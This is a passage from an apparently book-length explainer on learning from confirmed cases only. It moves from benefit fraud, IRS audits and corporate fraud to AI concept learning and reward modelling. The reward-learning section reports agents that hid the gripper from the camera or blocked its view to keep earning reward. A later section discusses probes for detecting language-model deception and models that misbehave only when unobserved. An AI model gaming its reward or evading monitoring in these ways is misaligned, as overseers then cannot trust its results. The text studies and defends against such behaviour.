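Suppose the investigators in the invented benefit example notice unusual households, and the agency holds back a fifth of its 251 confirmed cases for testing. About 28 of these 50 cases come from unusual households, 18 from households with shared finances and 4 from ordinary ones. The table compares the biased score, which ranks unusual households first, with a score that correctly ranks households with shared finances first.

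| Measure | Biased score | Correct order |
|---|---:|---:|
| Held-back confirmed cases in the top 4,000 | 56% | 12% |
| All violators in the top 4,000 | 11% | 24% |
| Chance that a held-back case outranks an unlabeled one | 91% | 85% |
| Chance that a violator outranks a lawful claimant (invented figures) | 85% | 86% |

The agency can calculate only the first and third rows, and the biased score looks better on both.

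The biased score's hit rate of 14% among flagged claimants is accurate, but it does not depend on how many violators the agency failed to flag. The 96,000 unflagged claimants include 4,440 violators, and the agency knows of only 111 of them. The flagged claimants therefore include 11% of all violators, but the agency would calculate 83% if it counted only the violators it knows of.

### Validation without confirmed negatives

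Many researchers who develop positive-unlabeled (PU) methods have chosen settings for them using test data with labeled negatives. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, object that people with real PU data have no such labels, and that anyone who did have them could use supervised learning. They compared 17 algorithms on four datasets and chose the settings with two measures that need only positive and unlabeled cases.

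One of these is proxy accuracy:

2α × (share of held-back confirmed cases flagged) + (share of all cases not flagged)

Proxy accuracy comes from rearranging the error identity behind the fewest-unlabeled-cases rule. With a fair sample of violations, it exceeds the true accuracy by α on average, so the classifier with the higher proxy accuracy is also more accurate. Calculating it requires the prevalence.

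The other measure, proxy AUC, is the chance that a held-back confirmed case outranks an unlabeled one, as in the third row of the table. It can be calculated without knowing the prevalence. If the confirmed cases are a fair sample of violations, an undetected violation outranks a confirmed one half the time, whatever the classifier. Undetected violations therefore pull every classifier's result toward 50% without changing which classifier scores best.

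No algorithm was best on every dataset and measure, and some of the early, simple ones did well. Choosing settings without negative examples often reduced performance only slightly. On one image task, nnPU reached 82.0% accuracy with settings chosen by proxy accuracy and 82.4% with settings chosen using the true labels. But Holistic-PU fell from 81.8% with the true labels to 50.2% with proxy accuracy, no better than chance. VPU reached 84.9% with proxy accuracy but only 65.7% with proxy AUC, even though the version chosen by proxy AUC ranked the images very well. Because a model can rank images well and still have a badly placed cutoff, Wang and colleagues recommend matching the validation measure to the intended use.

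They also found that researchers in earlier comparisons often mistakenly moved the confirmed cases out of the unlabeled set. This lowers the set's prevalence below the population's, but many algorithms assume that the two are equal. Putting the confirmed cases back raised the accuracy of one such algorithm from 80.2% to 85.9%. The mistake would matter little in the invented benefit, because removing the confirmed cases lowers the prevalence only from 5% to 4.8%.

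Neither measure can reveal biased detection, because both are calculated as if the held-back cases were a fair sample of violations. With the biased file and the correct prevalence of 5%, proxy accuracy implies an accuracy of 96.6% for flagging every unusual household and 95% for flagging nobody. The true accuracies are 92.1% and 95%.

### Random audits

A random audit tests the score directly. The agency draws cases by lot and investigates each one fully, so it observes violation rates without having to separate them from detection probabilities. The number of audits needed to estimate a rate is roughly

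n = p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

where p is the expected violation rate, m is the margin of error and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence.

| Household type | Expected rate | Margin | Audits | Violators found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 1% | 0.5 points | 1,521 | 15 |
| Shared finances | 30% | 5 points | 323 | 97 |
| Unusual | 14% | 5 points | 185 | 26 |
| All (invented figures) | | | 2,029 | 138 |

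An agency that doesn't know what rate to expect can assume 50%, which requires the largest sample, about 385 audits for a five-point margin. Ordinary households need a narrower margin because there are so many of them. A five-point error among them would amount to 4,200 violators, more than all the violators in unusual households and households with shared finances combined. With the margins in the table, the agency could estimate the total of 5,000 violators to within about 760.

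The agency should draw a separate random sample from each household type, because a single draw of 2,029 claimants would include only about 81 from unusual households. If the agency only wants to know which of the two suspicious groups has the higher violation rate, auditing about 100 claimants in each would give it an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The agency can then compare the audited rates with the scores. Here, the scores rise with the rarity of the household type, but the audited rate is highest among households with shared finances. The audit also shows that past detection was uneven. Investigators had found 140 of the 360 to 760 violators that the audit implies exist in unusual households, or 18% to 39%, compared with 2% to 3% of violators with shared finances. Households cleared in the audit are confirmed lawful cases, so the agency can use some of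 the results to train an ordinary supervised classifier and the rest to test it.

The audit burdens lawful claimants, since 1,891 of the 2,029 people audited have done nothing wrong. But the biased score would put 3,440 lawful claimants under investigation, all of them from unusual households.

Random audits also find few violators. If the agency can carry out 4,000 investigations a year, it would find about 560 violators by investigating only unusual households, but about 414 if it used half of the investigations for the audit. It would make up for this loss the following year if it switched to selecting households by shared finances, because 4,000 of those investigations find about 1,200 violators. An agency whose score was already right would not get this gain from the audit, but it can't know that beforehand.

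Even random audits can miss violations, as they do with offshore tax evasion. Suppose auditors recognize every undeclared partner in unusual households but only some of those in households with shared finances. The audit still ranks the two kinds of household correctly if auditors recognize more than 47% of the undeclared partners in households with shared finances, but below that it would confirm the biased ranking.

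### Random audits at the IRS

The IRS runs its random audits through the National Research Program. It draws a stratified sample, selecting returns at random within each of several groups, and examines each return almost line by line. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, report that the program covered between about 13,500 and 15,500 returns a year from 2010 to 2014. Random audits made up about 2% of audits for 2014. The IRS chose another 780,627 of that year's 148 million returns by other means, including risk scores and fixed rules.

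Ordinary audit results are weaker labels. About 70% of recent audits were done by mail, and if a taxpayer doesn't reply in time, the IRS generally disallows the disputed claim. A case may therefore count as confirmed only because the taxpayer didn't reply, and a classifier trained on such cases could partly learn to predict who doesn't reply.

Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to study whom the IRS selects. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so they estimated it from names and neighborhoods. They calculated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the difference was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers.

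One possible explanation was that Black claimants underreported more tax. Ordinary audits could not settle this, because they reveal underreporting only on the returns the IRS had selected. The researchers instead used Bayes' rule:

Pr(audit | group, k) = Pr(k | audit, group) × Pr(audit | group) / Pr(k | group)

where k is the amount of tax underreported. Ordinary audits supply the first factor, and audit records combined with the estimates of race supply the second. Only random audits can supply the denominator, which is how common that amount of underreporting is in the whole group. At every level of underreporting, the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate than others.

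The researchers then treated the randomly audited EITC returns as a small population with known violations and tested different selection rules on it. Each rule selected 1.45% of claimants, the share the IRS actually audited.

| Returns selected for audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest true underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |
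| Largest predicted underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Selecting returns by total underreporting would reverse the disparity, while selecting them by predicted overclaims of refundable credits, such as the EITC, nearly reproduces it. The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, but public documents describe its main EITC program as a search for ineligible credit claims. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that much of the disparity came from this choice of target. Choosing that target is a different fault from measuring unusualness, because overclaiming a credit is a violation, though only one part of underreporting.

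The choice of target explains only part of the gap. Selecting returns by true overclaims produces a gap of 1.1 percentage points, while selecting them by predicted overclaims produces a gap of 1.8 points. The researchers suggest that the available features, such as stand-ins for child custody, may predict violations better for one group than the other.

Changing the target would also cost more. The largest cases of underreporting mostly involve business income, and the IRS spends an average of $369.70 to audit an EITC return with substantial business income, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. The extra expense could still be worth it, because the returns with the highest predicted underreporting averaged $10,164 in underreported tax, compared with $5,952 for those with the highest predicted overclaims.

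Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, confirmed the findings and promised to change how the agency selects returns, according to CSSP, a US policy group.

Audits, too, place a considerable burden on innocent people. The IRS usually freezes the refunds of the lowest-income taxpayers during an audit, and audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they qualify for. But federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments, which in effect requires the IRS to do a minimum number of random EITC audits.

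Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that even these audits miss some underreporting, which would distort their comparison if auditors missed more in one racial group than in the other. They expect this to matter little for EITC claimants, because the underreporting that audits are known to miss is concentrated among people with the highest incomes. Random audits of filed returns also can't measure evasion by people who never file, and the errors they find may be honest mistakes, so estimates of tax fraud have to draw on other evidence. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) combines IRS fraud cases with simulations of undetected fraud and of the shadow economy, and estimates annual federal losses at $116 billion to $304 billion.

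The IRS now has fewer people to check a growing number of models. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 126 active uses of AI at the IRS, including audit selection, in June 2025, up from 10 reported in August 2022. The IRS's research and statistics group had lost 63 employees who worked on AI. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between fiscal years 2024 and 2025 and started about 30% fewer audits of individuals. These figures don't separate out random audits, but with fewer examiners, each random audit uses a larger share of the capacity left for investigating known risks.

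### Pairs of cases

An agency can test a score with less work by changing one fact in a record and scoring it again. To test for unusualness, it should change the fact to a rare value that has no bearing on the legal elements. Suppose 0.2% of claimants use a certain small bank. Changing a claimant's bank to this one makes her record much rarer, but gives no reason to think she has a partner. If her score rises, the classifier is responding to rarity or to something associated with the bank in past investigations.

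The fact changed in the test must also be irrelevant as evidence. Changing the household type from ordinary to unusual should raise the score even if the claimant lives without a partner in both versions, because the violation rate is 14 times as high in unusual households. The biased score rises 140-fold, and an agency that didn't know the true rates could not tell how much of that increase was justified.

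The reverse test uses two records that are about equally common but differ in a legal element. Suppose one claimant shares a tenancy with a sister and another shares one with a partner. If the score follows the legal category, it should differ between the two claimants, but it can do so only if the file records the relationship.

Paired tests can detect only the influence of facts in the classifier's input. Elzayn and colleagues define disparate treatment as different audit rates for identical returns whose filers differ only in race. The IRS's automated selection does not use race, so it would pass a paired test for race, yet the IRS audited Black EITC claimants nearly three times as often as others. Similarly, a classifier's scores could stay the same when only the small bank changes, but still change with rare combinations of facts. Combinations are harder to test because the agency may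 create records that no real claimant could have, and the scores for those records mean little.

### Comparing the score with an anomaly score

The agency could also train a pure anomaly detector on the same features and check how closely its output follows the violation score. The result is easy to misread, even though this seems like the most direct test for unusualness.

Across the 100,000 claimants in the invented benefit, the rarity score has a correlation of 0.87 with both the biased violation score and the true violation rates, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation with the biased score therefore does not show by itself that the system learned rarity instead of violations. Most claimants live in ordinary households, which are low on all three measures, and they dominate both calculations.

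The difference appears only among the other 16,000 claimants, where the biased score rises with rarity while the true violation rate falls. The agency can see in its own file that the score rises, but it needs audits to discover that the violation rate falls. A high correlation is therefore a reason to audit the groups near the top of the list, where a ranking mistake affects who gets investigated.

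A low correlation is more informative, because it makes it unlikely that the score mainly measures rarity as the detector defines it. But the result depends on the detector's reference population, since a score that follows rarity within each city may correlate only weakly with rarity in the whole country. A low correlation also doesn't rule out that the score measures something else irrelevant, such as the distance to an inspector's office.

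### Frauds exposed by the collapse of Arthur Andersen

Sometimes an outside event exposes violations that normal enforcement would have missed. Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies when its client Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, while journalists, investors and short sellers searched their accounts for more fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected.

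They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the companies could not have changed their behavior in response to the scrutiny. The estimate is a ratio:

detection probability = (share of other companies caught) / (share of former Andersen clients caught)

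Each share is a fraud rate multiplied by a detection probability. If fraud was equally common in both groups, the fraud rates cancel in the ratio. If the extra scrutiny also exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients, their detection probability is 1, and the ratio equals the normal detection probability. Feinstein's comparison of tax examiners works much the same way, with the best examiners taking the place of the extra scrutiny.

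| Type of misconduct | Large companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 29% | No data |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% | 42% |
| Securities fraud class actions | 47% | 29% |
| Enforcement releases by the stock market regulator | 52% | 64% |

Dyck and colleagues trust the first two rows for large companies most, because new auditors were well placed to find those problems. Together, those rows give a detection probability of 33%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 45%. From that, the researchers estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. These are alleged frauds that ended in settlements, so no court established intent.

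The assumption of equal fraud rates is fairly well supported. On eight measures for 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no more fraudulent than other companies. The researchers also compared misconduct discovered from 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, and found no statistically significant difference. The assumption that the scrutiny exposed every fraud is probably false. If some frauds at former Andersen clients stayed hidden, the normal detection probability is even lower than 33%. The same is true if Enron's collapse increased scrutiny of other companies too.

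The class action estimates also suggest that detection varies with company size. The estimate is lower for smaller companies, which Dyck and colleagues attribute to lawyers having less to gain from suing them. A classifier trained on class actions could therefore partly learn which companies are worth suing. The other two measures don't show the same pattern, and the estimate for enforcement releases at smaller companies rests on only 40 cases.

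Researchers could also use events like this to test a particular classifier's scores. They could train the classifier on frauds discovered before Enron's collapse and check how highly it ranks those exposed afterward. If it ranked these much lower than frauds discovered in the normal way, it would have learned what normally gets caught. The test would cover only the kinds of violation that the new scrutiny could reach. In one class action, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not disclosing that much of its revenue came from fixing prices with its rival Christie's. The accounts broke no accounting rule, so a new auditor would have had little reason to notice the violation.

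## Specifying concepts to AI systems

Teaching an AI system a concept by example is much like the benefit agency's problem. The examples correspond to confirmed cases, and everything else the system might encounter corresponds to unlabeled cases. The detection probability e(x) becomes the chance that an instance of the concept with features x is among the examples. If a designer gathers examples wherever they are easiest to find, e(x) will vary with x, just as it does when an agency's investigators notice odd households more readily.

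Unlike an agency, which scores claims that other people file, an AI system that acts can build the cases itself, including cases unlike any example. Often there is also no natural population to supply the unlabeled cases, so prevalence lacks the clear meaning it has among 100,000 claimants when the cases are all the objects a machine could make. *Communicating concepts in value learning* argues that even millions of good and bad examples would probably fail to convey a concept to a system with superhuman engineering ability, because they could not cover most of its options.

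In the invented benefit example, the agency mistakenly treated a high unusualness score as a sign of an undeclared partner. A designer can instead use unusualness as a warning that a case lies outside the examples the system was given and that its judgment of the case deserves little trust. This use does not assume that unusual cases are bad. The system responds to the warning by stopping or asking a person, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary check rather than an accusation.

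### Bits of unnaturalness

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, stated this warning mathematically in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. She imagines a machine that makes burritos by assembling atoms. Its designers give it the exact atomic arrangements of some ordinary burritos, but no examples of bad ones, and want it to make new burritos that are similar but not identical.

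The system first learns a probability distribution b over burritos from the examples. Taylor supposes it uses a variant of Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every computable pattern, favors those with short descriptions and needs unlimited computing power. If b matches the examples well, sampling a burrito from b should be about as safe as making one in the usual way.

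The danger arises when the machine can make only some of the burritos that b covers. Suppose every burrito it can make contains microscopic hostile robots. Such burritos are extremely improbable under b, but Solomonoff induction never assigns a probability of exactly zero. A machine that sampled from b but excluded every burrito it couldn't make would be certain to produce one with robots in it.

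Taylor therefore compares b with f, the distribution that the machine actually samples from:

u = log₂ of the largest value of f(x) / b(x)

She calls u the bits of unnaturalness. If the burritos the machine can make have one-eighth of b's total probability, restricting the choice to them makes each one eight times as likely, so u is 3. If they have a millionth of the probability, u is about 20.

A low u limits the harm. Let the cost of a burrito be any measure of harm that is never negative. For every burrito, f(x) is at most 2^u × b(x). Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all burritos gives

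average cost under f ≤ 2^u × average cost under b

With 3 bits, the machine's burritos are at most eight times as harmful on average as ordinary ones. The proposal's main attraction is that the designers don't have to know what makes a burrito harmful. At 20 bits the bound is much weaker. If one in a billion ordinary burritos caused a disaster, about one in a thousand of the machine's could.

The same largest ratio appears in PU learning, where its inverse is the ceiling on prevalence. Shared finances are six times as common among the invented benefit's violators as among all claimants, so the violators are 2.6 bits unnatural and can make up at most one-sixth (16.7%) of claimants. Lee and colleagues' smoothness condition, in its simplest form, also limits this ratio.

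Taylor's measure applies to a distribution, not to a single burrito. A commenter on her post suggested choosing individual burritos with low information content instead. The reply was that most of the information in a burrito comes from the jostling of its atoms, so this rule would favor small, cold, crystalline burritos. Every real burrito has an astronomically improbable arrangement of atoms, much as almost every claimant has a unique combination of features when the list of features is long.

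#### Taylor's objections

Taylor herself warns that the system could end up paralyzed, because any new way of making burritos produces burritos that were unlikely under the old ways. Most of these changes are harmless, but u does not distinguish them from the dangerous ones, and Taylor sees no clear solution.

The cost bound also ignores benefits. Making a burrito might change the course of history for better or worse, through long chains of small effects. Suppose half of all burritos eventually do 100 units of good and the other half do 100 units of harm. A system that could foresee this and made only harmful burritos would be just one bit unnatural. The average cost would double from 50 to 100, as the bound allows, but the average net effect would fall from zero to −100.

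Another problem is that slight unnaturalness accumulates over many burritos. When the machine draws burritos independently, their ratios multiply and their bits add. Ten burritos with 3 bits each have 30 bits in total, which raises the bound on the cost of the batch to about a billion times the ordinary cost. Taylor adds that someone who studied many burritos could infer most of f, which might itself contain a dangerous message. She suggests limiting how unnatural the process that produces f may be, but does not develop the idea in detail.

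Taylor also considers searching for a simple set of good burritos and assuming that the examples are a uniform sample from it. This would make the proposal similar to the fewest-unlabeled-cases rule, which requires a fair sample. She rejects the sampling assumption as too strong.

### Examples with an accidental feature in common

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, attacked the proposal through its examples. Suppose radiation from space has raised the level of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in the whole food supply. Every example burrito therefore has a high level, and the system learns this as a feature of burritos. By the time it makes its own, the level has returned to normal. None of the burritos it can make then resembles the examples, and their unnaturalness is infinite. (With Solomonoff induction it would be very large instead, since b is never zero.)

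The designers might respond by giving the machine more options. Suppose some example burritos contained bits of tin foil, so b accepts a little metal. The machine could then fill a burrito with tiny metal robots that remove ordinary carbon atoms to restore the high proportion of carbon-14. This burrito would match the examples better than a fresh, normal one does, so the option of adding robots lowers the measured unnaturalness.

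A reader objected that burritos full of robots would surely be very unnatural too. Armstrong agreed, but replied that b doesn't rule them out, whereas it rules out every normal burrito. He conceded that he could have chosen a better example.

The example is far-fetched, but the sampling problem is familiar. All the example burritos come from a period of high radiation, so they are not a fair sample of acceptable burritos. The system is still correct to warn that a normal burrito falls outside these examples, and a person who looked into it would see that the missing radiation doesn't matter. The harm comes when the system uses unnaturalness to choose among its options without asking anyone, because it is then again treating unusual options as bad ones.

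### Conservative concepts

In *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that a system should learn concepts that are both simple and narrow. In his example, the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept, and 4, 14 and 28 do not.

| Candidate concept | Simple | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Yes | No |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Yes | Yes |
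| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | Slightly less | Even more |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | No | As narrow as possible |

This is close to the fewest-unlabeled-cases rule, which picks the smallest candidate that contains every confirmed case. The candidates have to be simple, because otherwise the smallest would always be the list of examples itself. The evidence for the choice can still be weak. Four different numbers drawn at random from the nine odd numbers from 3 to 19 would all be prime 28% of the time.

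Yudkowsky worried about systems that search hard for the best way to satisfy a concept. A system trained on pictures of smiling faces to produce smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces, which satisfy a simple concept of a smile. A narrower concept might require a human head and actual pleasure. But he points out that the system might then hand out heroin, so he presents conservatism as one safeguard among several.

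He also explains why negative examples are not enough. If a designer labels a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin as bad, the system may not learn to avoid ricin, and adding ricin to the examples may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. Positive examples that happen to contain no poison could exclude all three, provided the system draws the boundary tightly around them. The boundary also has to enclose burritos rather than pictures of burritos, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. A camera image may not show whether a burrito is poisoned, just as a list of bank transfers doesn't show what a suspect knew.

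Yudkowsky's version of the warning applies to plans as well as objects. If the best plan for making a burrito includes an unfamiliar step, such as building nanomachines, the system can flag that step for the user. He cautions that a powerful search might still find dangerous cases that count as conservative.

#### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano (2016) replied that the proposal mixes two situations. In the first, the designers hope that the system will extend the concept of a burrito to new cases as they intended. Christiano felt "hopeless" about this. In the second, they have a judge, a process they can run to determine whether an object is a burrito, and the only worry is that the system will make mistakes about the judge's verdicts. He argued that the second situation needs no special work on conservatism, because a system that can learn what is definitely a burrito will produce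 definite burritos, since these reliably earn a reward.

Yudkowsky answered that generalizing cautiously from sample burritos looks much easier than defining an ideal judge, who would have to recognize every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a judge that the system couldn't tamper with.

Christiano thought the disagreement depended on how capable the judge has to be. If it has to be only modestly more capable than the system, using it is practical, because it needs to check only a small share of the burritos. A judge that checks 1% of them could use 50 times the system's resources on each and still use half as much overall. He said the biggest open problem in his approach was finding a way for the judge to win.

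Biased examples can't skew a random audit of 1% of the burritos, but the audit reveals only what the judge can detect. If the judge misses a poison that the system can use, more checks won't help, and a warning that a burrito is unlike earlier ones might be the only sign of trouble.

EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes tests of this kind of warning on language models. The methods tried to detect when a model's internal activity on a test example differed from its activity in training. On some datasets, the score ranked an anomalous example above a normal one more than 95% of the time, and more than 99.9% of the time when it also used statistics from the test set. Like unlabeled cases, those statistics help because they show what the new population looks like. On other datasets, no method was very accurate.

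### Rewards learned from successful demonstrations

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible, so designers specify a task through its reward. Instead of writing a formula for it, they can show the agent successful demonstrations. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier learns to separate an expert's demonstrations from the agent's own attempts. The agent earns more reward when its attempts more closely resemble the expert's.

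*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) pointed out that GAIL's classifier treats every attempt by the agent as a failure, much as an agency might treat every unlabeled claimant as lawful. This does little harm at first, because the agent nearly always fails. Once some attempts succeed, the classifier can separate them from demonstrations only by details irrelevant to the task, such as the lighting, and the reward for success falls.

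Xu and Denil instead count demonstrations as confirmed successes and the agent's attempts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. Let α be the share of successes in the mixture, δ₁ the classifier's penalty on a case if it is a success and δ₀ the penalty if it is a failure. The classifier minimizes

α × (average δ₁ over demonstrations) + [average δ₀ over attempts − α × (average δ₀ over demonstrations)]

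The bracketed term estimates the penalty from real failures by subtracting the share that successes contribute. The true penalty can't be negative, but training a large neural network on limited data can push the estimate below zero. Non-negative PU learning (nnPU) therefore stops training from lowering the estimate further once it falls below a set limit.

The experiments used three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one. The researchers supplied 50 demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 200 for stacking. Every method learned to walk almost as well as the expert. The PU version beat GAIL on lifting and came close to the expert. It also beat GAIL by a wide margin on stacking, but didn't reach the best possible performance.

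A further test shows why. Xu and Denil held back some demonstrations and some known failures from training on the lifting task. Both classifiers recognized the failures. But as training went on, GAIL's classifier began to reject the held-back demonstrations, which means it had memorized the ones it trained on. The PU classifier continued to accept all the held-back demonstrations.

The researchers set α, the assumed share of successes in the agent's behavior, by hand at 0.5 after trying several values. Low values made the classifier treat everything as a failure, and high values made it treat everything as a success. The true share changes during training, since the agent succeeds more often as it learns. At the end of training, the classifier accepted about half of what the agent did, but this may largely reflect the chosen α, so it does not measure how often the agent succeeded. *Offline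 Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applied the same formula to stored robot data and again used 0.5 throughout.

Xu and Denil acknowledge that α determines only how many attempts count as successes, while the classifier's design determines which ones. An unfair sample of demonstrations could distort that selection. If every demonstration lifted the banana by its left end, the classifier might reject good lifts by the right end, and that kind of success would then have, in enforcement terms, a detection probability of zero.

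#### A warning about the reward itself

The same paper also uses unusualness deliberately. If a reward model has learned to predict people's ratings of some of the situations an agent might encounter, the agent can exploit the model's mistakes about unfamiliar situations. In the lifting task, one agent dropped the object but kept earning a high predicted reward because its gripper was out of the camera's view. In the stacking task, an agent learned to block the camera's view of all the objects.

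Xu and Denil trained a second PU classifier, with rated situations as positives and the agent's own experience as the unlabeled mixture. "Positive" here means that the reward model is reliable, not that the behavior is good. The agent received no reward in any situation the classifier scored at 0.5 or less. Agents trained this way performed about as well on lifting as agents trained on the true reward.

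This warning can also make an agent too cautious, because it gets no reward for discovering a better but unfamiliar method. In these tasks the problem was small because the ratings came from every stage of an earlier agent's training, from its first random movements to competent performance.

#### Rewards from copied answers

Language models have a similar problem when their makers learn from what users do. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, studied feedback such as copying an answer. A copied answer is presumably a good one, but an answer that nobody copied may be good or bad. Users also copy useful facts much more often than pleasant conversation. The share of answers that users copy is therefore

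Pr(copied | x) = Pr(user acts | x) × Pr(good answer | x)

which is the formula for the agency's score in a new setting. A reward model that treats uncopied answers as bad will partly learn which answers people tend to copy, and a chatbot trained on it could come to favor facts over conversation whatever the user wants.

Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to estimate whether an answer is good and another to estimate whether the user would act. It uses both to estimate how likely each uncopied answer is to be good, then retrains them on those estimates. The researchers tested it on three collections of rated answers by hiding the ratings and simulating which answers users would copy. The table shows R², the share of the variation in true preferences that the reward model explained.

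| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncopied answers treated as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| nnPU | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain on the first two collections comes from no longer treating uncopied answers as bad, a change nnPU already makes. A language model trained with the new method's rewards also behaved more safely. It scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, compared with 0.84 for the crudest reward and 0.91 for the best competing method.

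The paper proves that the method is unbiased if its estimates for the uncopied answers are correct, but those estimates are hard to get right. The two models would explain the copying equally well if they were swapped, a problem Weng and Engelhard pointed out for violation rates and detection probabilities. In the simulation, the chance that a user acted depended on the true preference, so the experiments do not test the bias in the paper's own example, where that chance depends on the kind of conversation.

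Another recent method needs only one positive per question. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026), a large model supplies that positive by answering the question. A small model then treats its own answers as unlabeled and scores them using the large model's answer as a guide. A correct answer that takes a different approach could score poorly because it differs from the guide.

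### Detecting misconduct from a few examples

Developers also want to detect when a language model deceives its users, and they may have only a few proven cases to learn from. One tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its output. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples and many more negative ones.

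The researchers used two tasks. For spam, the probes read the activity of Google's Gemma-2-9b as it processed emails, with 1,750 legitimate emails as negatives. For honesty, they read the activity of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B as it answered questions under pressure, with 340 honest answers as negatives. A typical question asks when the Eiffel Tower was completed but adds that the user's boss insists on the wrong year. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly without the pressure, so a wrong answer under pressure was dishonest and not just mistaken.

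The table shows how much the extra negatives improved the five best probes, compared with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. AUC is the chance that a positive outranks a negative, and recall is the share of positives that a probe catches when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

| Test | Positives in training | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
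| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives helped most when positives were scarcest. They did not clearly help on text messages, which included a kind of spam missing from the probes' training data. Tyagi and Heimersheim also used another language model to write extra spam. Doubling the positives this way worked about as well as doubling them with real spam, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to detect the writing model's style.

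The parallel with PU learning is only partial, because every negative in these experiments had a correct label. A developer with millions of ordinary conversations doesn't know that all of them are honest. If 1% of 1,750 supposedly benign examples were undetected deception, that would be about 17 positives, more than the ten labeled ones. The problem is worse for the models that motivate the paper, which misbehave rarely, or only when they expect to escape notice. Proven instances would be unrepresentative because the misconduct is meant to go undetected, and the best-hidden instances would be among the negatives.

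*Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently. A probe trained on ten lies told to please a boss might therefore miss sabotage. Ye and colleagues' detector similarly began to miss boots as it learned to find shirts.

Half of the test cases were positives, which makes the probes look more reliable than they would be where deception is rare, as balanced tests did for the models of company accounts. If one conversation in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 100 false alarms for every deceptive conversation. A developer could still use the probe to decide which conversations to examine first.

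### Stating the category in words

All of these methods learn the category from examples. A designer can instead write the category down and have a language model apply it. The argument that this escapes the PU problem has four premises:

1. Someone can state the conditions of the category in words, without referring to past cases.
2. The model knows what those words mean.
3. The record contains the facts that the conditions are about.
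4. The model decides by comparing the facts with the conditions.

If all four are true, the result depends only on the rule and the facts, not on s or e(x), so it doesn't matter which violations investigators found in the past. The model could recognize a kind of violation that nobody has detected, which no amount of training on confirmed cases can guarantee. This advantage is greatest where enforcement has been most uneven.

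#### Early tests

*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) tests a system that scores texts for compliance with 13 legal instruments, including Canadian and Quebec statutes and the Charter of the United Nations. The system classified all 15 test texts correctly, five as compliant and ten as non-compliant. Because the test was small, the 95% interval for the system's accuracy runs from 80% to 100%.

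The texts were also easy. In one, an invented government bans all medicine exports to another country, including essential medicines for civilians. The ten violations scored between 0 and 0.05 and the compliant texts between 0.90 and 0.98, so the test included no borderline case. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault acknowledge that a model might recognize such violations without consulting the law. For every text, the system gave the model the same short summary of the law, based on three passages, instead of the provisions relevant to that text. The test shows that the software works but hardly tests the four premises.

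#### Whether words can state the category

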